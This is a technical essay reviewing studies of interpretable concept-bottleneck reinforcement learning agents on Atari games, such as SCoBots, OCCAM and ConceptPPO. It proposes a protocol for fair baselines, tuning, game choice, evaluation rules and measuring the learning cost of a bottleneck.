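Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots performed at least on par with the deep agents on all nine games and slightly better on five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. The unguided scores broadly support this, although the leads on Seaquest and Tennis are smaller than one standard deviation of the SCoBots' own scores. On Boxing, the guided agents scored 69.0 points and the deep agents 90.3, which does not support the conclusion. On Skiing, the unguided and deep agents have the same average score and standard deviation,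 but both did worse than random play, so their tie does not show how the bottleneck affects performance.

The deep agents were also weak on some games. In an older version of the Atari environments, the researchers' own deep agents scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo after 20 million frames. In the version used for the comparison, they scored 2,127 and 790 after the same number of frames. The newer version repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, which makes play harder. The researchers also clipped rewards in the older version but used raw rewards in the newer one. They trained SCoBots on raw rewards too, but the change may have affected the deep agents more if their convolutional network depends more on clipping. The learning rate was 0.001 for SCoBots and 0.00025 for the deep agents.

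Even so, there is no sign that forcing decisions through objects and relations lowered scores on these games. The effect on sample efficiency is less clear, because Delfosse and colleagues plot learning curves but do not calculate how many frames each agent needed to reach a given score.

### Relations and detection errors

Relations mainly help the tree, which is the readable final policy, and do little for the network that learns the game. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the network agents did noticeably worse on only one of the nine games, Seaquest, while the tree agents got worse on six. A network can subtract one position from another in its first layer, but a tree compares a single number with a threshold at each branch. With the vertical distance between ball and paddle as an input, the tree can test whether the ball is higher in one branch. With only the two separate positions,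 it needs many branches to approximate the same test.

The relations also take time to compute. Three objects form 3 pairs, but 20 objects form 190, and each pair can have several relations. Unguided SCoBots took 12 hours 27 minutes to train on average and more than 25 hours on Seaquest, while the deep agents averaged 10 hours 47 minutes. Only the guided SCoBots trained faster than the deep agents, averaging 7 hours 35 minutes, although Delfosse and colleagues say that SCoBots in general were slightly faster. They attribute the slow cases to code that calculates the concepts one after another on a single processor, so better code could reduce the training time.

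The object lists in these experiments were almost perfect. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues made 5% of detections fail and added random errors to each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Performance dropped clearly only on Kangaroo. This is encouraging because the errors also affect the relations. If errors in successive frames are independent, the error in a displacement calculated from two positions has a standard deviation of about 4.2 pixels. But they ran this test only on the network agents, not on the trees. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than systematic ones, because an agent can reduce random noise by averaging over several frames, but averaging can't recover an object that the detector always misclassifies.

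### Help that the frame count leaves out

The near-perfect objects came from *OCAtari* (2023), a set of Atari environments that reads objects from the console's memory. SCoBots received the correct positions at every step, while the deep agents had to find the objects in the pixels. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did it to limit computation. Their comparison leaves out the training needed to learn g, and it counts any benefit from information the deep agents never had as a benefit of the bottleneck.

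For guided SCoBots, a person also chose which inputs and actions to keep. Delfosse and colleagues removed colour values from the agent's inputs in all nine games. In Pong, they also removed the opponent, to stop agents from following the enemy paddle instead of the ball. They removed actions too, cutting the 18 joystick actions to 8 in Kangaroo. Having fewer actions makes exploration easier with or without a bottleneck.

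Such choices can lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the researchers removed each boxer's previous position, speed and velocity, so the guided agent had no direct information about movement. This may be why it scored 28 points less than the unguided one.

The extra rewards helped even more. The Kangaroo reward favours moving left on some platforms and right on others, with a bonus for climbing, so it guides the agent along the route to the top. In a separate Pong test, a random agent needed about 2,230 steps to earn a reward. With an added reward based on the vertical distance between paddle and ball, an agent at the start of training hit a winning shot about every 820 steps. Concepts make such rewards easy to write, but the faster learning comes from the reward and should not count as a benefit of the bottleneck.

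Designing the rewards took trial and error too. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. The frames used on the failed design are part of the total needed to produce the final agent.

### Learning the objects from pixels

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the memory reader with a learned detector, SPACE. It learns by compressing each image into a background and a set of objects, then reconstructing the image. A training scheme called MOC uses motion to improve the object positions and encourages similar representations of the same object from one frame to the next. A clustering step sorts the objects into classes, and a tracker follows them between frames. PPO then trains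 a network on the resulting relations, and ECLAIRE converts the network into if-then rules.

The table gives average game scores for agents with two-layer networks. "Pruned" agents used fewer concepts. For comparison, the deep agent of Delfosse and colleagues scored 16.4 on Pong and 90.3 on Boxing.

| Policy and source of objects | Pong, all concepts | Pong, pruned | Boxing, all concepts | Boxing, pruned |
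|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, memory | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Rules, memory | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| Network, learned detector | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Rules, learned detector | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

These figures separate the loss in score at each stage. On Boxing with all concepts, switching from memory to the learned detector lowered the network's score by 28 points, and converting the network to rules lowered it by another 13. On Pong, the detector lowered the score by less than a point, but the rules lowered it by 24. Pruning reduced the loss from the rules on Pong to about 2 points, but it lowered every score on Boxing. The standard deviations come from only five test episodes and do not measure how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

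Detection accuracy did not predict how much worse the agents played, so it can't replace measuring the score of an agent that uses the detector. The detector had its best overall accuracy on Boxing and often missed the ball in Pong, yet performance fell more in Boxing. One possible reason is that a punch lands only at the right distance, so small position errors matter, whereas a Pong agent can extrapolate the path of a ball it briefly loses.

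Detection errors can be systematic. In Skiing, the detector correctly identified about four of five objects on average but classified many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train a Skiing agent, because the game's delayed rewards require additional techniques.

The detector learned without labels, but it still depended on human choices. Grandien and colleagues restricted detection to areas where the relevant moving objects could appear, which excluded scores and timers. The relation step also required the expected number of objects in each class to be specified in advance.

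### Masking the screen down to its objects

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) introduces OCCAM, which keeps the input as an image but blanks everything outside a box around each object. An ordinary convolutional network then processes the masked image. The mask is fixed, so it avoids the training problems of a learned one.

OCCAM has several versions. "Object masks" keep the original pixels inside the boxes. "Planes" give each class of object its own black-and-white image, so they also show what class each object belongs to. Blüml and colleagues compared agents using these versions with agents that received the full screen and agents that received only a list of object properties. They trained every agent with PPO for 40 million frames, using three seeds on each of 12 games. The scores below are interquartile means, which drop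 the top and bottom quarters of the results and average the rest.

| Game | Full screen | Object masks | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 526 | 199 |
| BankHeist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,274 | – |
| Bowling | 67 | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 380 | 49 |
| Freeway | 32 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Frostbite | 47 | 47 | 49 | 63 |
| MsPacman | 3,174 | 5,880 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
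| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
| Skiing | −3,204 | −3,235 | −3,206 | – |
| SpaceInvaders | 543 | 906 | 988 | 378 |

Removing the background usually did little harm and sometimes helped a great deal. On MsPacman, agents scored higher without the maze on the screen, even though they had to move through it. But agents using the object list lost about half their score or more on Amidar, Breakout, MsPacman and Riverraid.

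This qualifies the SCoBots result. On the four games in both studies (Bowling, Boxing, Freeway and Pong), the object list came close to the full screen here too. The large losses are all on games that Delfosse and colleagues did not test, though they named the maze in MsPacman as a limit of their approach. The object list in this study had no precomputed relations, which could account for part of the gap, but removing relations had rarely hurt the SCoBots' networks.

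Missed detections can't explain the losses either, because the planes and the object list both took their objects from OCAtari. The planes preserve the layout of the screen and suit a convolutional network, while the list reduces each object to a few numbers. The agents with planes also received four frames, and those with the object list received two. The experiment shows that the form of the concepts can hurt performance on some games, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

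The Skiing scores show how much the added reward matters. Blüml and colleagues changed the training reward for Skiing to include the skier's orientation, speed and progress. When tested with the original reward, their full-screen agent scored −3,204, better than the reference human's −4,336. Guided SCoBots had scored −6,530, and the deep agents without extra rewards had scored −23,004. The two studies differ in other settings, but an agent evidently doesn't need a concept bottleneck to play Skiing well once it has a helpful reward.

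Blüml and colleagues claim in their abstract that OCCAM reduces sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs. They report scores only after the full 40 million frames, with no learning curves or counts of frames needed to reach a given score, so the claim remains untested. Some of the final scores also depend on the test conditions. When the previous action was randomly repeated, as in training, object masks fell behind the full screen on SpaceInvaders, scoring 688 against 745. The planes kept a clear lead at 1,557, but each run took 6 to 10 hours to train, compared with 2 to 4 for the full screen.

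### How much weight to give the concepts

An agent can also learn its concepts and its policy together. Grupen did this with ConceptPPO in games for several agents, such as one in which they cook together in a shared kitchen. These are not Atari games, but the method raises a problem that any jointly trained concept bottleneck has to solve. The training loss is

L = L_RL + λ · L_C,

where L_RL is the usual PPO loss, L_C measures the errors in the predicted concepts, and λ sets how much those errors count. The environment supplied the correct concepts at every step.

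Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ from 0.01 to 10. Up to 0.5, ConceptPPO matched the final reward of ordinary PPO. Its performance fell above 0.75, and from 5 it dropped to zero in every kitchen except the simplest. Grupen attributes this to the concept errors dominating the gradient, so that the network learns to predict the concepts but not to cook. If the concept and reward gradients are equally large at λ = 1, the concept gradient is ten times as large as the reward gradient at λ = 10.

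A limit on the overall gradient could make this worse. Grupen's best setting for the gradient norm was 0.5. If this capped the combined gradient, as is usual with PPO, a large concept error would push the gradient over the cap, and scaling it back down would also shrink the updates that improve the policy.

The threshold of 0.5 is not a general rule, because λ depends on how a designer measures the concepts. L_C sums the errors of all concepts, so adding concepts raises its total weight. Units matter even more, since measuring positions in pixels on an 84-pixel screen instead of as fractions of its width multiplies the squared error by 84², or 7,056. An Atari experiment would need its own search over λ, and the frames used in that search count toward the method's total.

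When λ is small, errors in the concepts add little to the loss, so the network may use the concept values to pass along other information that helps it play, a problem known as leakage. Grupen tested for this by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones in trained agents. Reward fell slightly, so there was some leakage but not much.

Training the policy and the concept predictor together did not seem to be decisive. In the simplest kitchen, Grupen also blocked the policy's gradient from reaching the concept predictor, and the final reward was about the same. All these results concern final reward, not learning speed. Delfosse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zabounidis and colleagues, also multi-agent, that reported lower sample complexity with a concept bottleneck. Joint training can therefore help in at least some settings.

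### Concepts from pretrained models

Recent work tries to replace the human expert with a model that has already learned the concepts. *GRAIL* (2026) extends an agent that combines logical rules with a neural network. The earlier agent needed a person to write a function for each predicate, such as "left", whose correct meaning can vary between environments. In GRAIL, a large language model writes approximate functions instead, and the agent uses them as extra supervision while it learns what each predicate means in its own environment.

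*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to pick out relevant objects from a written description of a robot's task. The policy learns to reconstruct these object concepts as a side task and earns an extra exploration reward based on how accurately it does so. The policy doesn't have to act on the concepts, so this isn't a bottleneck. Mao and colleagues chose this design because the vision-language model's concepts may be wrong, and they report efficient exploration on five simulated tasks even with noisy predictions.

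A pretrained model saves expert time, but it brings in knowledge from outside the game and takes computation to run. It may also fail on concepts that are hard to see. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that most concept-bottleneck research assumes concepts that are easy to perceive and to tie to the input. That assumption is reasonable for a ball, but less so for a concept like "this route is a dead end".

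### Putting detectors, labels and expert time in the account

The table lists what each kind of agent received from outside its own reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Source of concepts | Choices made by people | Cost outside policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots, unguided | Console memory | Properties and relations | A detector, if memory is unavailable |
| SCoBots, guided | Console memory | The same, plus pruning and extra rewards | The same, plus expert time and failed designs |
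| Grandien and colleagues' agent | Learned detector | Detection areas, object counts, pruning | Training the detector |
| OCCAM | Console memory | Form of the mask | A detector, if memory is unavailable |
| ConceptPPO | Labels during training | Concepts and λ | A label for every concept at every step |

Some of these costs are in frames and can go straight into the comparison. Let P be the number of frames the plain agent needs to reach a chosen score, and B the number the bottleneck agent needs once its detector works. Let D be the frames used to train the detector, and F those spent on abandoned designs beyond the tuning that the plain agent also received. Then

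extra frames = B + D + F − P.

Suppose the plain agent needs 10 million frames and the bottleneck agent needs 8 million, so the learning curves show a saving of one fifth. If training the detector took another 4 million frames, with none spent on failed designs, the bottleneck agent needed 12 million in total, 2 million more than the plain agent. If four such agents share the detector, each one's portion is 1 million frames and its total is 9 million, 1 million fewer than the plain agent. A report should give both totals, because a reader training only one agent can't divide the detector's frames among several. Frames that train both the detector and the policy should be counted once.

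Labels and expert hours can't be converted into frames at a fixed rate, so they need separate entries. Labelling 5,000 images at 30 seconds each takes about 42 hours. If those labels save 2 million frames, they save about 9 hours of play at the console's normal speed. The labelling would not be worthwhile in an emulator, which can run much faster than that, but it could be on a robot.

Separating the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the extra information also requires giving the plain agent the same help. It can receive the same added rewards and reduced set of actions. It can also learn to predict the same concepts in a side branch, much as Mao and colleagues' policy does, while still choosing actions from unrestricted features. If this agent learns as fast as the concept-bottleneck agent, the labels produced the gain. If it learns faster, the difference is how much making the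 policy act through the concepts slows learning.

Concept labels should be counted as supervision even when an emulator supplies them without human effort. Grupen's agents trained for 25 million steps, with correct concept labels at each one. A person labelling one step per second without a break would need 289 days to provide as many.

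## Setting up a fair comparison: baselines, ablations, games and evaluation rules

Two agents can differ in more than the bottleneck and concept labels. Network size, tuning, the choice of games and the rules of the final test can each shift a score as much as a bottleneck might. A researcher should settle all of these before the main runs, because anyone who has seen the scores may prefer the settings that favour one agent.

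### A baseline that lacks only the bottleneck

The baseline should be the same agent without the bottleneck, trained in the same code. A published score for an agent of the same name is not a substitute, because implementations can differ widely in performance. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, gave Rainbow a larger network and new settings, and their agent reached a median human-normalized score of 205.7% on 53 games after 10 million frames. They list another implementation of Rainbow that reached only 50.4% after the same number of frames. Whether a bottleneck agent with a median of 120% looked excellent or poor would depend on which Rainbow it was compared with. Pham and Cangelosi built their agent on Schmidt and Schmied's version.

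Removing the bottleneck usually changes the network's size, and the total parameter count is a crude guide to how much that matters. Nikulin and colleagues count 1,686,693 parameters in the standard three-layer network. About 95% of them are in the layer that connects the final 7 by 7 grid to 512 units. If a bottleneck left a 14 by 14 grid at that point, with the same 64 features per location, this layer would be four times as large. Schmidt and Schmied's network avoids this growth with a pooling layer that shrinks any grid to 6 by 6 before the fully connected layers.

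Equal parameters do not guarantee equal computation either. A first layer with 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels has 8,192 weights over four frames, whether the filters move four pixels at a time or eight. On an 84 by 84 pixel screen, each filter covers 400 positions with steps of four and 100 with steps of eight, so the layer with steps of eight, where positions don't overlap, does a quarter of the multiplications. When no baseline matches the bottleneck agent in both parameters and computation, the researcher can train two, one matched on each. If the bottleneck agent falls behind both by a similar amount, network size is unlikely to explain the gap.

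An attention mask allows a more exact baseline, which keeps the multiplication step but replaces the learned weights with a constant. A constant of 1 leaves the features unchanged. For a softmax mask over 196 locations, a constant of 1/196 reproduces the average shrinkage without favoring any location. Comparing these two baselines isolates the effect of shrinkage, and comparing the second with the real mask isolates the effect of weighting some locations more than others.

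### Equal tuning

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. A bottleneck inserted into an existing agent usually inherits the hyperparameters chosen for the network without it. Schmidt and Schmied compared learning rates, network widths, loss functions and ways of normalizing the layers, all on an ordinary encoder. Pham and Cangelosi's published Rainbow settings match Schmidt and Schmied's except for the exploration schedule, which lasts 1 million frames instead of 500,000. The IFE therefore runs on settings selected for the ordinary encoder it is compared with.

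Schmidt and Schmied also chose their settings for runs a fifth as long as Pham and Cangelosi's. They dropped the component of Rainbow that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of their average, partly because earlier experiments had shown its main benefit only after about 40 million frames. They raised the learning rate fourfold and suspected that the original rate suited longer training.

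Inherited settings can slow an agent's learning for reasons unrelated to readability. Adam makes up for smaller gradients only while they stay well above ε, the constant in its denominator, which is 0.005/256 (about 0.00002) in Schmidt and Schmied's agent. Suppose that the gradients for a filter are typically about 0.001, so the update has almost its full size. If a uniform softmax mask divides those gradients by 196, they fall to about 0.000005, roughly a quarter of ε, and the update shrinks to about a fifth of its full size. These gradient sizes are invented, but a researcher can measure the real ones in a few minutes of training.

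The best evidence on whether settings transfer comes from Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They varied 12 kinds of hyperparameter in two agents on 26 games, with five seeds each, for about 108,000 training runs. For each hyperparameter they ranked the values by final performance and measured how far the ranks moved when the agent, the amount of experience or the game changed. For a value h of a hyperparameter with n values, the shift is

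shift(h) = (highest rank − lowest rank) / (n − 1),

and the hyperparameter's overall score is the average shift over its values. A score of zero means that the ranking never changed.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that good settings mostly transfer between agents, since every score for that comparison was below 0.5. That threshold is lenient, because even a complete reversal in the ranking of three or more values between two agents gives a score of only 0.5 to 0.67. Both agents also use Q-learning and neither has an interpretable bottleneck, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent with an attention mask can use the same settings as the agent it is compared with.

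But they also found that settings mostly did not transfer from 100,000 agent steps to 40 million frames, and that Adam's ε was one of the two most important to retune. Settings transferred worst between games. The ranking of batch sizes, the number of stored experiences in each update, sometimes reversed from one game to another, as it did between Kangaroo and Gopher.

Retuning a baseline can even reverse a published result. Obando-Ceron and colleagues recount how the SimPLe agent beat Rainbow in a test with little data. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for that amount of data, and the retuned version beat SimPLe. Among other changes, it updated its network after every step instead of every fourth step.

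Studies differ in whether their agents share hyperparameters. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one shared set for its Atari agents. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learning rate of 0.0001 for DQN and 0.0000625 for Rainbow. A shared set is easier to defend when it did not come from either agent, but if one agent is an established design, the set usually came from that agent.

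A limited hyperparameter search for both agents, starting with the learning rate, is a reasonable compromise. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the learning rate was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm across 54 Atari environments, though this may not carry over fully because some of those algorithms learn from fixed datasets instead of playing. Adam's ε should come next because it interacts with the mask.

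Each agent should get the same number of tuning trials. Testing four learning rates on three games with two seeds takes 24 runs, and testing two more values of ε at the best learning rate takes another 12. At Schmidt and Schmied's speed of 7.5 hours per run of 10 million frames, the 36 runs take 270 hours per agent on one graphics card. The researcher should also report results with the inherited settings, because if a gap disappears after tuning, the bottleneck needed different settings but did not have to slow learning.

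### Separating the overlap from the mask

The HUE removes the overlap between convolution windows and adds a mask. A 2×2 ablation, which trains every combination of the two changes, can separate their effects.

| First layers | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | A | B |
| Non-overlapping | C | D |

All four versions keep the same later convolutional layers. In the contrasts below, each letter stands for that version's average score.

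| Contrast | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A − B | Cost of the mask when windows overlap |
| A − C | Cost of removing the overlap when there is no mask |
| A − D | Cost of both changes together |
| B + C − A − D | Extra cost of combining them |

The last contrast matters because objects cut by patch borders may do more harm when a mask has already weighted the pieces separately.

For example, if the scores are A = 100, B = 95, C = 97 and D = 80, the mask alone lowers the score by 5 points and removing the overlap alone lowers it by 3. Doing both lowers it by 20, which is 12 more than the sum of the separate effects. Without version C, a researcher would see the masked agent's score fall from 95 to 80 when the overlap was removed, and might conclude that non-overlapping convolutions are bad encoders in general.

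Pham and Cangelosi's experiment does not include that version. Their baseline corresponds to A, their "CNN with attention" to B and the full IFE to D. Their fourth agent has only the HUE, so it belongs in a second square, where every version lacks the later layers. Nikulin and colleagues' main comparison covers only A and B because their encoders overlap throughout.

The second square, A′ to D′, tests whether later layers repair the damage. Comparing D with D′ is not enough, because extra layers may help any network. The informative quantity is

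(A′ − D′) − (A − D),

which is how much smaller the cost becomes when the later layers are present. If they add 30 points to the plain agent and 35 to the readable one, only 5 points come from repair. To keep the depth constant as well, a researcher could replace the later filters with 1 by 1 filters instead of removing the layers. Such filters process each location separately and cannot rejoin a divided object. Any pooling would have to stay the same in both versions, because it also combines neighbouring locations.

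The overlap should change while the grid stays the same, so that the mask keeps the same number of locations. For a 14 by 14 grid, the non-overlapping layers have 3 by 3 and 2 by 2 filters, with steps of three and two pixels. Overlapping layers can produce the same grid with 5 by 5 and 4 by 4 filters, the same steps, and one pixel of padding on each side. With 32 filters in the first layer and 64 in the second, the larger filters add 26,624 weights, less than 2% of the standard network's total. They also widen the input area that each location depends on from 6 to 14 pixels across. Adding overlap on a fixed grid always widens this area, so A − C measures the combined effect of overlap and wider context.

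### Which games to use

Running all 57 games gives the most complete results but takes a lot of compute time. The table uses Schmidt and Schmied's 7.5 hours per run and assumes three seeds and 10 million frames. Its error figures come from *Atari-5*.

| Games | Hours on one graphics card, per agent | Typical error in estimating the 57-game median |
|---|---|---|
| All 57 | 1,283 | None from game selection |
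| The 26 of Atari 100k | 585 | Not given |
| Atari-10 | 225 | 7.2% |
| Atari-5 | 113 | 10.4% |

Training for 50 million frames would multiply the hours by about five.

The five games of Atari-5 are Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter chose them by collecting published results for 62 algorithms, putting the normalized scores on a logarithmic scale and searching for the five games whose weighted sum best predicted the median score over all 57 games. The method works well for roughly ranking an agent among others. But the drop in performance from an interpretable bottleneck is a difference between two similar agents, and it may be smaller than the prediction error.

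Comparing two agents partly cancels the errors they share. When Aitchison and colleagues applied Atari-5 to four algorithms from a newer paper, the estimates were off by 18.9% on average, but by only 6.7% after they divided every score by Rainbow's. Even so, Atari-5 missed a clear difference between two of the algorithms, estimating medians of 96% and 95% when the true medians were 109% and 129%. A bottleneck that lowered the median by 15% could go unnoticed in the same way.

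Using the small set also means assuming that scores on different games rise and fall together as they did for earlier algorithms. A bottleneck can break this pattern by failing on one kind of game. Atari-5 includes none of the six games in Nikulin and colleagues' study, so it could not directly reveal a collapse like DAQN's on BeamRider. The 26 games of Atari 100k also omit BeamRider, Enduro and SpaceInvaders. Researchers can train agents for longer on these 26 games, as *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* does with 5 million frames.

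Some games can't show how much a bottleneck hurts learning, however many times the agents play them. After 10 million frames, Schmidt and Schmied's agent scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0.3% of human level on Private Eye. If the plain agent has learned nothing, adding a bottleneck can't lower its score. The same agent scored 21.0 on Pong, where the maximum is 21, and 99.7 on Boxing, where the maximum is 100. Two agents that reach the maximum get the same score even if one is much better. Nikulin and colleagues left out Pong for this reason. *Atari-5* also found that scores on Pong and Tennis barely predict the overall median.

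A game at its ceiling can still show a difference in learning speed, because one agent may reach 21 points in Pong after 2 million frames and the other after 6 million. A game at its floor shows no difference unless one agent scores above the floor. Including games that show no difference makes the average loss smaller. If 10 of 57 games show no difference and the other 47 show an average loss of 10 points, the average loss across all 57 is 8.2 points.

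The researcher should use an earlier agent's published scores, taken at a similar amount of experience, to decide which games are informative. Choosing them from the new baseline's scores would exclude any game on which the baseline failed and the bottleneck agent succeeded. The full table should still include every game.

Games used for tuning should not count in the final result. Machado and colleagues recommend separate training and test games. *Atari-5* offers Assault, Ms. Pacman and Yars' Revenge for tuning, but the first two are also in Atari 100k, so tuning on them leaves 24 Atari 100k games for the final result. Obando-Ceron and colleagues warn that settings chosen on three to five games may work poorly on the others, a risk that affects both agents, but not necessarily equally.

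### Rules for the environment

The original Atari console has no source of randomness, so the same actions from the start of a game always produce the same result. An agent can exploit this by memorizing a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for the best sequence and repeats it. After 50 million frames, the Brute scored 6,909 on Asterix, while DQN scored 3,501. Memorization would hide how much a bottleneck slows learning, because an agent that barely uses the screen loses little when a mask covers part of it.

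Their remedy is sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability ς and otherwise carries out the new one. With ς at the recommended value of 0.25, the Brute's score on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same value.

The probability that a new action starts exactly k frames late is ςᵏ(1 − ς). (Machado and colleagues print this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped.) At ς = 0.25, three quarters of new actions start at once, and only 0.4% are delayed for a whole four-frame step. Some code might apply the rule once per step instead of once per frame, which would delay a quarter of new actions by at least four frames and make the game harder, so both agents need the same implementation.

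Schmidt and Schmied instead had the agent do nothing for up to 30 frames at the start of each episode. This varies the starting position but leaves everything after it predictable, and according to Machado and colleagues, the delay has no effect in Freeway.

Episodes also need a common time limit, because the limit affects which strategy scores best. Schmidt and Schmied stopped episodes after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. *Atari-5* points out that in Demon Attack a short limit rewards taking risks to score quickly, while a long one rewards staying alive. A bottleneck that hides distant threats from the agent could therefore lower its score more under a long limit.

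In many games the player has several lives. Some researchers end a training episode whenever the agent loses one, which teaches it that losing a life is bad. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, because the life counter is game-specific information and using it this way can lower performance. Ending episodes at each lost life could also distort a bottleneck comparison by giving the agent a signal it would otherwise have to work out from the screen.

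Machado and colleagues also recommend measuring training in frames, including skipped ones, instead of episodes. Better agents often survive longer, so a fixed number of episodes gives them more experience and exaggerates their lead.

### Keeping the best snapshot

Many researchers save snapshots of an agent during training, test each one and report the best result. Schmidt and Schmied saved one every million frames, which gave them 10. The original Rainbow study trained for longer and had 200. To test whether the number mattered, Schmidt and Schmied saved snapshots twice as often, and apparent performance rose by about 10% although the training had not changed.

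This happens because the highest of several fluctuating scores tends to be above their average, and the gap grows with the number of scores. If snapshot scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87.

Comparing each agent's best snapshot favors the less stable agent, even when both have the same number of snapshots. Suppose both agents average 100 points, but the standard deviation across snapshots is 10 for the plain agent and 30 for the bottleneck agent. The best of 10 snapshots would score about 115 for the plain agent and 146 for the bottleneck agent, so a bottleneck that made learning erratic could seem to improve it. The SCoBots comparison also kept the best of about 40 versions of each agent.

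Schmidt and Schmied tested their chosen snapshot a second time. This removes the luck of a single test but not the advantage of picking a good moment in an unstable run. Machado and colleagues instead recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes before the agent reaches each of several fixed amounts of experience, without selecting a snapshot.

Replacing failed runs has a similar effect. Pham and Cangelosi ran several experiments on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge because the agent sometimes settled into doing nothing. If a researcher replaces failed runs for only one agent, that agent's average will be too high. Both agents should have the same number of runs, and their averages should include every run.

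### Random moves during the test

*Prism* shows how a difference in test rules can look like a benefit of the bottleneck. The method trains an ordinary agent, freezes its encoder, and sorts the encoder's features into 64 clusters. A new policy then receives only the number of the current cluster. On a 7 by 7 Go board, the DQN agent won 64.1% of games with this bottleneck and 54.5% without it.

The paper attributes the gap to the random moves that only the ordinary agent made during the test. This is plausible, since one random move can lose a game of Go, but its author did not check by turning exploration off. With the other learning algorithm, PPO, the results were 99.1% with the bottleneck and 98.5% without it, both too close to 100% to show much difference.

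The Go test was also too easy to reveal lost information. A third agent, trained to imitate a Go program, assigned every position it encountered to the same cluster. Its policy therefore had no information about the board, yet it still won 98% of its games. The same method failed on Breakout, where the PPO agent's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. *Prism* attributes this failure to the clusters not preserving the ball's motion.

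In Atari, a 1% rate of random moves means about 270 random moves in an episode of 108,000 frames. Machado and colleagues note that agents with some random moves tend to score better than agents that always take their top-rated action, perhaps because a random move can free an agent that is stuck. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict, so both agents need the same rule for random moves.

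### A protocol to copy

1. Build the baseline by removing only the bottleneck, and train both agents in the same code. Report parameters, multiplications per decision and training time.
2. For a mask, add a baseline with constant weights. For an encoding like the HUE, train all four versions of the 2×2 ablation, and repeat them without the later layers if the budget allows.
3. Give every version the same tuning budget on separate games, starting with the learning rate and Adam's ε. Report results with the inherited settings too.
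4. Use all 57 games if possible. With fewer, add games where earlier bottlenecks failed, such as BeamRider. Use an earlier agent's scores to mark games at their floor or ceiling before training begins.
5. Set sticky actions to 0.25 on every frame, limit episodes to 108,000 frames and end them only when the game is over. Keep the action set, rewards and image processing identical.
6. Fix the number of seeds and the amounts of experience at which to compare scores. Count skipped frames, and keep every run.
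7. At each of those points, report the average of the last 100 training episodes. If a separate test is necessary, use the same rate of random moves for every agent and do not select the best snapshot.
8. Publish the score of every run on every game, along with the learning curves.

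## Computing the cost from learning curves, across games and with its uncertainty

After training, the researcher has several learning curves per game for the plain agent and several for the bottleneck agent. Let p(n) and b(n) be the average HNS of the plain agent and the bottleneck agent after n frames. The cost on one game can then be a difference in score, a difference in area or a ratio of frames:

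score cost = p(N) − b(N)

area cost = (1/N) · ∫₀ᴺ [p(n) − b(n)] dn

frame ratio = T_b(τ) / T_p(τ)

N is the training budget, and T(τ) is the number of frames an agent needs to reach the score τ. Dividing the area by N gives an average score over training, which has the same unit as the score cost.

The three measures can disagree. Here are the curves for an invented game:

| Frames (millions) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
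|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Bottleneck agent | 0% | 15% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

The score cost is 10 points at 8 million frames and zero at 20 million. If we connect the measurements with straight lines, the plain agent averages 52% over the run and the bottleneck agent 46%, so the area cost is 6 points. The plain agent reaches 50% after 8 million frames and the bottleneck agent after 10 million, so the frame ratio is 10 / 8 = 1.25, which means the bottleneck agent needs 25% more experience.

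The area cost depends on when training stops. If both agents stayed at 80% until 40 million frames, it would halve to 3 points with no change in early learning. The frame ratio depends on the threshold, and is 1.20 at a score of 20% and 1.14 at 75%, so a researcher should fix several thresholds in advance. A quarter, half and three quarters of an earlier agent's published score on each game would work better than the same HNS levels for every game, because Rainbow scores 4% on one game and over 5,000% on another.

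Studies also differ in how they turn a noisy run into a score. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages each run's return over the last 10% of training. This is steadier than a single test, but in a run of 50 million frames it covers 5 million frames, and the agent may still be improving during them. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* averages over every episode of the run. The result is similar to the area under the learning curve, except that short early episodes count as much as long late ones.

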